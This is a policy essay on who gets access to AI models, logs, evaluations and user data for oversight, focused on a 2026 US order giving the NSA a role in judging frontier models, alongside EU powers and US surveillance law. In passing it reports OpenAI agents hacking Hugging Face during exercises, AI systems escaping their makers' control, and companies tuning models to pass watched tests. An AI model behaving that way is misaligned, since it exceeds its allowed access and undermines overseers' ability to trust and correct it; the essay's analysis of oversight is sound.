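# When AI oversight powers sit with security and intelligence agencies

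## What AI oversight needs to see, and what else that access allows

AI oversight means checking whether AI companies and their products meet a standard of safety or security. Most of what an official would want to examine is private. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google holds the trained model, the records of what the model did, the results of its own tests and its users' conversations. Outsiders see only the finished service, so whoever checks the company needs access to this private material. The question of who should have that access became pressing in June 2026, when a US executive order gave a leading part in judging advanced models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government networks. An agency that also spies, hacks or polices can use the same material for that work.

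Suppose an official at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, asks an AI company for 30 days of logs from one of its models to look for misuse. Logs are the company's records of what its models and staff did: users' prompts, the model's answers, the commands it ran, and internal tests. This example is invented, but it is similar to real requests. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests dealt with "monitoring how models are used", among other issues, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

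A month later an intelligence service asks for the same 30 days of records. The company's engineers run the same export and hand over the same file, which includes people's questions about illness, work and marriage. The AI Office uses the file to learn about the company, including how often people seek help with a cyberattack, how often the model refuses, and how quickly staff notice. It can do nearly all of this with a code in place of each account name, and its work ends with a finding and perhaps a fine. The intelligence service wants to identify individual users, where they were and who they were in contact with, so a code is of little use to it. What it learns often gives it grounds to collect more. The company can dispute the AI Office's finding publicly, but it may not be free to tell anyone that the intelligence service made a request.

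### Oversight and surveillance

Oversight means checking a company or a product against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which private auditors of the most capable ("frontier") systems use secure access to non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices "against relevant standards". Surveillance means collecting information about people or foreign states, usually without their consent. EU law also uses the word "surveillance" for a form of oversight. The power to evaluate AI models, set out in the European Commission's *Article 92* page on the AI Act, is in a chapter on "Market Surveillance", the EU's term for ordinary product checks, such as those that remove unsafe toys from sale.

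Surveillance and product checking also differ in how much secrecy they need, because surveillance usually fails if its target knows of it, while product checking depends on a standard that people can read. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points to drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where government works with some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can later review. Hickok grants that government has a reason to classify a test of hacking ability, because a public test would show adversaries which exploits the government can detect. But if the test is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it consistently.

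The two activities overlap when the standard concerns what users do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, information security, and social effects such as addiction or the facilitation of self-harm. An auditor can test for unintended behaviour, or for weak protection against theft, without reading real conversations. This is much harder with misuse, because somebody has to look at what people typed to learn whether a company catches those who want help with a weapon. An inspector who finds a plan for an attack will not ignore it, even if the task was only to gather statistics.

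### Weights, logs, evaluations and user data

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety checker gains from access to them. A checker with black-box access can only ask the model questions and read its answers. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so the checker can miss rare failures or hidden triggers. White-box access, which is access to the inside of the model, also lets the checker calculate which changes to a prompt push the model toward a forbidden answer, trace the internal signals that accompany a behaviour, and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find out whether its trained refusals hide a dangerous ability.

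An agency with other tasks would have another reason to value fine-tuning, because the training that exposes a dormant ability also makes it available. The agency would then have a private copy with the safeguards removed, and the developer could not see how the agency used it or take it back. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost the use of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, during an export-control dispute between the company and the administration, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. An agency with its own copy in a government data centre could not lose access that way.

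Yet a checker hardly needs a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues list ten techniques for testing a model directly, from standard question sets to fine-tuning. All ten work if the auditors can run any process they like, short of copying the weights, on a model that stays in the company's hands. A demand for the weights therefore needs some further reason, such as fear that the company will watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them, a weakness that Casper and colleagues see in black-box testing. EU law addresses that fear in another way. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission make a company switch off any logging of the Commission's own access, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This protects the test when a product regulator runs it, but an intelligence agency with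 the same right could use the model in sessions that no outsider could reconstruct.

Logs let overseers establish what an AI system did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, reconstructs much of what happened from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The Decoder reports that for later incidents METR wants the ability to run all the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data.

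Those agents were working on hacking exercises, and logs of such work are sensitive for reasons other than privacy. If a model finds a flaw that a program's maker has not yet repaired, the log contains the flaw and possibly the commands that exploit it. A safety checker can use that log as evidence that the model has passed a threshold, but an agency that breaks into foreign networks can use it to get into any computer that runs the program. Logs also reveal how a company builds its models. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let METR publish only thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had included more than a hundred.

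An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers run many of these before a release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside checkers who see the results can find blind spots and badly set thresholds, and so miss fewer dangerous abilities. But anyone with a full set of results may also learn which model is best at which kind of intrusion, and what it took to get past the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues worry that this knowledge would help adversaries if it leaked. An agency that runs hacking operations could get the same knowledge through its oversight role.

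The same paper raises a commercial risk. Evaluators who review several companies can unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Even the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal its size and design. A government that favours a national AI company, or collects economic intelligence abroad, could use either kind of information.

User data means identifiable people's prompts to an AI service, the service's answers, and their account details. A checker can use it to learn whether the service harms real people and whether banned users come back under new accounts. This rarely requires names, but investigators want them, as a warrant to OpenAI showed in 2025. An undercover agent of Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal police agency, had been talking with the administrator of several websites for child abuse material, who mentioned using ChatGPT and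 described particular prompts and answers. The government then obtained a warrant for the identity and other conversations of whoever had entered those prompts, and OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly narrow, since such distinctive text was unlikely to point to the wrong person. The worry is that later warrants could be broader. Investigators have already made Google name everybody who searched for a given phrase, and a "reverse prompt warrant" would do the same with AI conversations.

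At present, the company limits what agencies can obtain, to some degree. OpenAI's police request policy (2025) requires valid legal process, a stated period and enough information to identify the account unambiguously. These checks would not apply to searches of a 30-day log that an agency held itself, because the log would already contain every account and the agency would search it after the handover, where no company lawyer would see the search.

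Government requests for user data are increasing. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 13 requests for content, meaning what users typed and what the service answered, and 57 for other details such as names and payment records. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 146 and 620. National security requests are harder to track because US law lets companies publish their number only as a range. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024, after a one-year delay. Disclosing account details can also cause harm, even though they contain no conversations. The NSA's bulk collection of American phone records covered only numbers and times, but Just Security recounts that when Edward Snowden exposed the program, policymakers had to confront how much such records reveal at scale.

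Users once had some protection because there were too many conversations to read, but they no longer do. METR's investigators could not read all their transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". An intelligence service could process 30 days of everybody's conversations in the same way. In testimony for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Guariglia (2026) opposes the use of generative AI for mass surveillance partly because government secrecy hides the models' mistakes from lawmakers and the public. METR could publish its doubts about its AI agents, but outsiders would have no way to judge a classified analysis, and errors in it would affect individual people.

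### How much leaves the company

Forms of access can be roughly ranked by how much ends up outside the company. At the lowest level, an official puts questions to the model through an interface that the company runs. Only the answers leave the company, and it can see every question unless logging is switched off. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum an audit requires, and describes stronger access as bringing the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

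Testers also have good reason to ask for models with reduced safeguards, because a refusal hides what a model could do for someone who got around it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's civilian AI testing unit, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent body, NIST. The announcement says that developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. This access gives testers answers that the public never gets. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses such a model for help with a cyberattack. CAISI's agreements also provide for testing in classified environments, where the developer presumably sees much less of what the testers do.

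On-site inspection is harder to classify, since inspectors may read a great deal and take away very little. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from an outline of the terms. A state inspector would be unlikely to accept that condition.

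The highest level of access is a copy of the weights. Once the recipient has one, the company has no control over how the recipient uses the model, and the recipient can make further copies.

The European Commission's regulation of July 2026 covers access through an interface and access to source code, weights and the computers that host the model. It extends to every level of access that the company's own employees have. The main limit is that access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. Technical barriers can add another limit by preventing inspectors from taking away everything they can examine.

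Evaluators also need enough time with a model. Outside evaluators have complained of having too little, and Charnock and colleagues mention two organisations that had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the US order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of early access. A month would let evaluators design tests for the specific model and repeat them. It would also give an agency that runs hacking operations a month with a tool that hardly anyone else has.

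### Voluntary, pressured and compelled access

Voluntary access depends on an agreement that the company could decline. CAISI's testing works this way, and so did METR's visit. Brundage and colleagues complain that such contracts are customized and that the public rarely sees their terms.

Pressure is harder to document. In June 2026 OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of trusted partners, and said the US government had asked it to, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). That month's order rules out mandatory licensing, so formally the company could have refused. Anthropic's experience suggests what may follow a refusal. Defense One reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it declined to relax limits on certain military uses of its models, and that Anthropic had to sue to get parts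 of the government's action temporarily blocked. Neither case was about an inspector's access, but a company asked to share its logs voluntarily will remember both. The law firm Linklaters warns clients that what is voluntary today may not stay voluntary.

Compelled access is access that a company must give by law or face a penalty. Under the AI Act, the penalty is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Euronews reported that the AI Office turned to formal requests after it found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. Compulsion can leave the best written record of these arrangements, even though it looks like the harshest. A request for access under Article 92 must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline and the possible fines, so the company has specific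 terms to contest, which it lacks under an informal understanding. Under any of these arrangements, the users whose conversations are in the logs have no say in whether the company grants access.

### Who might be asking

Signals-intelligence agencies intercept communications and break into computers, mostly abroad, and would benefit most from model weights and knowledge of unpatched flaws. Domestic intelligence services such as Britain's MI5 look for spies and terrorists at home, and would benefit most from user data. Police also want user data, to investigate crimes, but they may have to present it as evidence in court, where a judge and a defence lawyer can ask how they obtained it. Cyber-defence bodies find weaknesses in their own country's networks and get them repaired, so they would want to get a flaw recorded in a log fixed.

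Several agencies combine these tasks. The NSA both intercepts and defends. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the agency has experimented with Anthropic's Mythos for both purposes, testing the defences of US military networks and seeing how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, includes the National Cyber Security Centre. The FBI is both a police force and a domestic intelligence service.

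"Security agency" here covers intelligence services, signals-intelligence agencies and police bodies, because they all have a surveillance mandate, meaning a legal duty or power to collect information about people or foreign states without their consent. Standards institutes and product regulators have no such mandate and count as civilian bodies.

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One points out that this could mean using a company-run service, installing a version inside government, or getting access for security testing, which are very different levels of access. Kosiba added that a human will always check the agency's use of AI against the law. CAISI is a civilian body, but evaluators from across government may take part in its tests, and national security experts from other agencies regularly give feedback through a task force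 it convenes.

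## The United States in 2026: the NSA as judge of frontier models

Until June 2026 the US government did most of its testing of advanced AI models through CAISI, under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in 2024, promising access to their major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US lawmakers, says those agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the first two to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and President Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

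CAISI had signed up five leading developers and completed more than 40 evaluations, which gave it a good claim to become the government's permanent tester. The NSA and the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments already belonged to its task force, so the dispute that began in May was mostly about who would be in charge.

*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) reported that the administration was sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. According to Defense One (2026), Commerce officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a third, pro-industry camp and reported that announcements about CAISI's testing had disappeared from NIST's website.

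Trump was about to sign an executive order that month. The draft gave the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Trump called off the ceremony hours beforehand, telling reporters that nothing should get in the way of the American lead over China. The version he signed in June kept the NSA's role but shortened the review to 30 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had reportedly led the pro-industry opposition to the draft, called the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying a release.

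### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework for developers. They are the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the director of the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The agencies they must consult include the Commerce Department, which had been running the government's tests a month earlier.

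The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a set of scored tasks, which here presumably involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The order leaves the details to the agencies. CAISI's tests also cover biological and chemical weapons, but the order limits this test to hacking, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the scheme. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, towards protection against threats like cyberattacks.

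Officials then need a threshold, the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order is ambiguous about who sets it. It directs the three departments to build the test and "determine the threshold", but the next sentence reads, in part, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". That could refer to the threshold, to the verdict on a particular model, or to both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. Defense One reports only that the director decides which systems meet the threshold. Senator Ted Budd, in a letter to the White House (Budd (2026)), reads the passage to mean that the agencies set the threshold and the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

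The director must consult others before making the determination, including the head of CISA, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. This shorter list omits Commerce. The director only has to consult these officials and can overrule their objections.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose "trusted partners", organisations that will get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

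Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to let a group of banks try a model from 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January. The banks and other partners would then have access before the public for as long as the developer and officials thought useful, since the order sets no length for that stage.

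The order gives access to "the Federal Government" without naming the agencies that may use it. It also doesn't specify the form of access, so either a company-run interface or a copy of the weights would fit the wording. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirements on use matter to a company worried that an agency will do more with its model than test it. Depending on how strict they are, they could bar the NSA from using a model or its test results in foreign operations, or allow it to. The order leaves these terms to the framework and to whatever the parties sign.

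The last part of section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a general ban, because it only stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers they hold under other laws. It also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that thought officials had turned the voluntary review into a licence would need to sue under some other law.

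### What a developer can refuse

Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, on the developer's position: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Handing over a model is optional, but the NSA can measure a model against a classified test that the developer cannot see or contest. The NSA might not tell the developer the result, because the agencies share assessments only "as appropriate".

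In practice a developer has somewhat more control than this suggests, at least before release. If the company keeps the model on its own computers and declines to take part, the NSA cannot run it and can only guess at its capabilities from earlier models or from what the company publishes. After release, the agency can use the product as any customer can and score it without asking, but the period of early access is over by then.

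The label carries no penalty under the order. Formally, it only determines which models the government asks to see, but a company may still have reason to fear it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The administration did this outside the voluntary scheme, apparently through the letter imposing export controls that Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) mentions. A company whose model the NSA has labelled as unusually good at hacking might reasonably expect officials to consider powers outside the scheme next, and might cooperate for that reason.

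The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' design, their training data and the results of their own attempts to break the safeguards. It also warns that a government store of such details would attract attackers. The government, for its part, may miss problems because developers can decline to take part, the threshold can exclude important models, and 30 days may be too short for a review.

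In August the White House told major developers that the scheme would not include open-weight models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download. The NSA can still examine such a model without an agreement once it is released, but defenders lose their head start. That head start would matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a company can switch off access to a closed model but cannot take back weights that people have already copied.

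### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among them, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the *Journal*'s account. The *Journal*'s unnamed sources linked the decision to fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

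Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He argued that published findings help other researchers and the companies that build tests. He also cited CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which alerted American businesses considering its models to security vulnerabilities in them. Budd did not oppose the NSA's new role. He praised the agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked the White House to let it work with CAISI and to allow CAISI to publish "to the extent possible".

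Publishing some results could help attackers, which is a reason to keep those results secret but does not explain a halt to everything. CAISI published its latest DeepSeek evaluation on 1 May, less than six weeks before the *Journal*'s story, and a comparison of Chinese and American models can leave out attack details.

CAISI had not resumed publishing the reports by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported on the unit in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The unit had no permanent head. One director lasted days in April, and the successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of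 America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The unit's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees could now alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could raise the unit's profile and perhaps its funding. If the critics are right, civilian control doesn't guarantee independent testing, and the same political pressure could reach the NSA, whose director also answers to the president.

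### Whether the review is running

The White House announced at the start of August that it had met the deadline for the framework. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Shortly before, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed open questions, including how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

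Most of what outsiders have learned since then comes from a lawsuit. On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets people ask for government documents. It sued on 1 September. The government soon produced 132 pages from the White House science office. They were almost entirely blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. On 30 October, the administration told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 remaining records.

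The government withheld the records but had to supply an index describing them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, nearly all of them emails, went to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September and named the trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore approving partners five weeks before the framework was finished. Either someone had decided that a model was covered before the deadline for setting the threshold, or whoever compiled the index applied the term in hindsight. The index does not name companies or models, but the first date fits OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 in June.

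The emails also bear on Protect Democracy's complaint, made in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), that officials now decide which developers may release a model and which customers may use it. The order supports only a weak version of the claim about developers, since it gives officials no power to block a release. The claim about customers has better support. According to the government's own description, the partner lists derive from confidential customer lists sent to the national cyber director's office, and officials then told the developers which partners they had cleared. A firm that wants early access to a powerful model to protect its systems therefore depends on a decision for which the government has published no criteria.

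The legal basis is also secret. Asked for documents about it, the government pointed to a draft executive order dated 24 May, which includes discussion between the national cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It is withholding that draft as privileged, and for the framework it also relies on the national security exemption. As far as Bot Mutiny could find, no court had ruled on these grounds by early November.

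By early October the government had used the process to review top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to sources quoted in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Those sources say the Commerce Department manages the reviews, which is surprising because section 3 only requires other agencies to consult it. Perhaps Commerce deals with the companies and runs the practical testing while the NSA decides on the label. Or the sources may be describing CAISI's older agreements, which continue alongside the new scheme. Either way, a developer would deal with a civilian department and could not easily tell how much of its material went on to the NSA.

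The NSA's part is the hardest to establish. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke on 27 August of "a lot of conversations" with the industry, especially the companies that make frontier models. But he did not name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. None of these accounts shows that the director has formally designated a model, or that the NSA has received one through the scheme.

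Kosiba's wish for access to "all the models" also goes well beyond the order, which offers a month with closed models above a threshold. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed three days after the order, comes closer. According to Defense One, it directs defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. It also directs the NSA's AI Security Center and other parts of government to help companies protect their data centres and AI technology, which could include joint testing and research, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA thus deals with the same few companies as a judge of their models, a customer and a security adviser, and it already uses Anthropic's Mythos experimentally.

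### The task force and the accord

The administration then added two broader AI arrangements. On 29 September AI executives met Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary safety accord, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing". On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal work on AI.

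The task force includes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names Clayton alone as leader, while Curi calls Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, a co-chair. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff and has 120 days to do its work. Kupor has suggested that it might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies.

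The task force coordinates and advises, and nothing in these accounts gives it a right to obtain models, logs or user data. As director of national intelligence, Clayton oversees the US intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and he will now shape the advice on which parts of government should oversee AI. Kupor expects him to keep "close tabs" on the intelligence community. Clayton's appointment may help restrain the agencies, but it also gives their interests an advocate at the head of the task force. Ferguson could argue for consumers, though the Federal Trade Commission has no formal part in section 3.

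The accord relies on the companies to check themselves. On 3 December, task force officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By the same day, the companies are to announce how they will put controls in place to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

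The terms the White House announced give no intelligence agency access to anything. The company hires the auditor, and its own board reviews the result. Kupor and other officials believe this rivals traditional government oversight because outside audits and reports to the board carry serious consequences under securities law. Presumably they mean that a listed company could face legal action if it learned of a danger from its auditor and hid it from investors. But by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, and if it later asks for the auditors' findings, it will matter which agency receives them.

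For now, the intelligence agencies get access to privately held models and information mainly through other channels, all of which depend on cooperation. They can work with CAISI on its tests, receive a covered model under section 3 if the developer agrees, or buy and borrow models under the June memorandum. Section 2 of the order adds a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the Treasury was to form in consultation with the NSA's director and others. Section 3 mentions only access to models, though a company could offer logs and user data with them.

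### Setting the standard and applying it

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the order lets the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right technical knowledge can catch errors. It proposes bringing in outside assessors and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision.

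If the test is too easy, ordinary models will pass the threshold and developers will lose time on needless reviews. A developer might suspect this but could not prove it without seeing the test. If the test is too hard or measures the wrong skills, a dangerous model will reach the public without the early review that the order was meant to provide, and people would probably discover the mistake only after an attack.

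The criticism rests on a plausible but uncertain reading of the order. If "such a determination" refers only to verdicts on particular models, then the Treasury and CISA share in setting the threshold and the director only applies it. Even then, the NSA helps write the test that its director later uses. The unpublished framework may settle which reading is correct. The federation goes too far in suggesting that nobody could catch an error, because the director must consult CISA, which has its own cybersecurity experts. But CISA cannot reverse the decision, and the order does not require anyone to record a disagreement.

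The NSA's defenders can reply that regulators often do both jobs. The Associated Press story on CAISI describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses the results and also sets national safety standards. Hardly anyone wants a separate agency for each task. The NSA knows more about hacking than almost any other public body, so splitting the work could give half of it to people who understand it less. A single decision-maker is also quicker, which matters when the whole review lasts a month. And a wrong label has mild consequences, at least on paper, because the developer only receives a request, which it can decline.

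This is a good reply to the complaint about combining the two tasks, but the comparison with car safety raises Hickok's objection about secrecy again, because the highway agency publishes its crash data while the test, the threshold and the framework for AI models are all secret.

The highway agency also has no use for the cars beyond testing them. The NSA, by contrast, may benefit from setting a low threshold, because it can ask to see each covered model a month before anyone else outside the company. There is no evidence that the director has done this. But the agency's deputy director wants all the models, which makes the NSA an awkward choice to decide, alone and in secret, how many it may ask for.

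Some members of Congress want more than a better voluntary scheme. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A smaller step would be to let CAISI publish reports again. These would not reveal the NSA's threshold, but they would give outsiders a second measurement of some of the same models. The government would find it hard to ignore a large disagreement between the two measurements.

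## Laws that can force an AI company to hand over material

Officials keep every power they have under other laws after the June order, and they can use several of those powers without a developer's agreement. Congress wrote the American laws for telephone companies, email services and arms factories. How far they apply to an AI company depends on questions that courts have barely begun to answer, such as whether a chatbot is a communications service and whether a trained model is a product that the government can order.

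### Warrants and subpoenas

American investigators usually obtain user data under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which federal, state and local agencies can all use. In practice, they need a search warrant to read stored conversations, which a judge issues on probable cause to believe the material contains evidence of a crime. A subpoena usually needs no judge, but under the act it yields only account details such as a name, connection times and a means of payment. The company may tell the user about the demand unless a judge forbids it.

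The act covers services that carry messages and services that offer the public "computer storage or processing". A chatbot fits the wording about processing fairly well. If a court disagreed, users would lose more than police would. Police could still get an ordinary search warrant, but the act would not stop the company from volunteering users' conversations to the government, as it does for covered companies outside listed exceptions such as emergencies.

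Investigators face few limits on what they may do with conversations once they have them. The warrant has to describe what they may take, and a defendant can ask the trial court to exclude anything beyond that. People who aren't charged may never learn that anyone read their conversations.

Prosecutors can also use ordinary warrants and grand-jury subpoenas to obtain a company's own records. In an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, they could demand the agents' logs and OpenAI's internal test results. The company could ask a judge to cancel a subpoena that was unreasonable or oppressive.

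The 2025 warrant for information about whoever had typed certain prompts into ChatGPT concerned one suspect, but private litigants have made a far larger demand. In the copyright suit that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers' lawyers may use the conversations only under a protective order, which is stricter than the rules most police work under.

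The number of government requests OpenAI reported, both for content and for account details, grew about elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. Some of this increase must be because OpenAI had more users, and the counts don't show how many people each request affected.

All these powers depend on what the company has kept. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company began requiring customer data to be kept for 30 days with its Fable model, to help it study and stop "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards. This is a sensible safety measure, but it also means the police can ask for the data during those 30 days.

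### National security letters and Section 702

A national security letter is a written demand from the FBI for customer records held by a communications provider. A senior FBI official certifies that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying, and no judge approves the letter beforehand. The FBI can use the letter to get account details and records of who contacted whom, but not the content of conversations. It can forbid the company to mention the letter, though the company may consult a lawyer and ask a court to lift the ban. The FBI may pass the records to another agency only if they are clearly relevant to that agency's work.

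The FBI would probably learn less from a national security letter about a chatbot user than about a telephone customer, because the user corresponds only with the chatbot. The useful information is in the conversation itself, which an intelligence agency would seek under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

Section 702 lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence jointly authorise surveillance of foreigners outside the United States. They send directives to providers, which must help collect the targets' communications and keep the matter secret. The NSA does most of the collecting, and the FBI and CIA receive some of the material. A special surveillance court approves the general rules each year, including those for keeping and searching the material, but does not approve individual targets. A provider can challenge a directive before that court.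 The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI has repeatedly broken the rules on searching for them.

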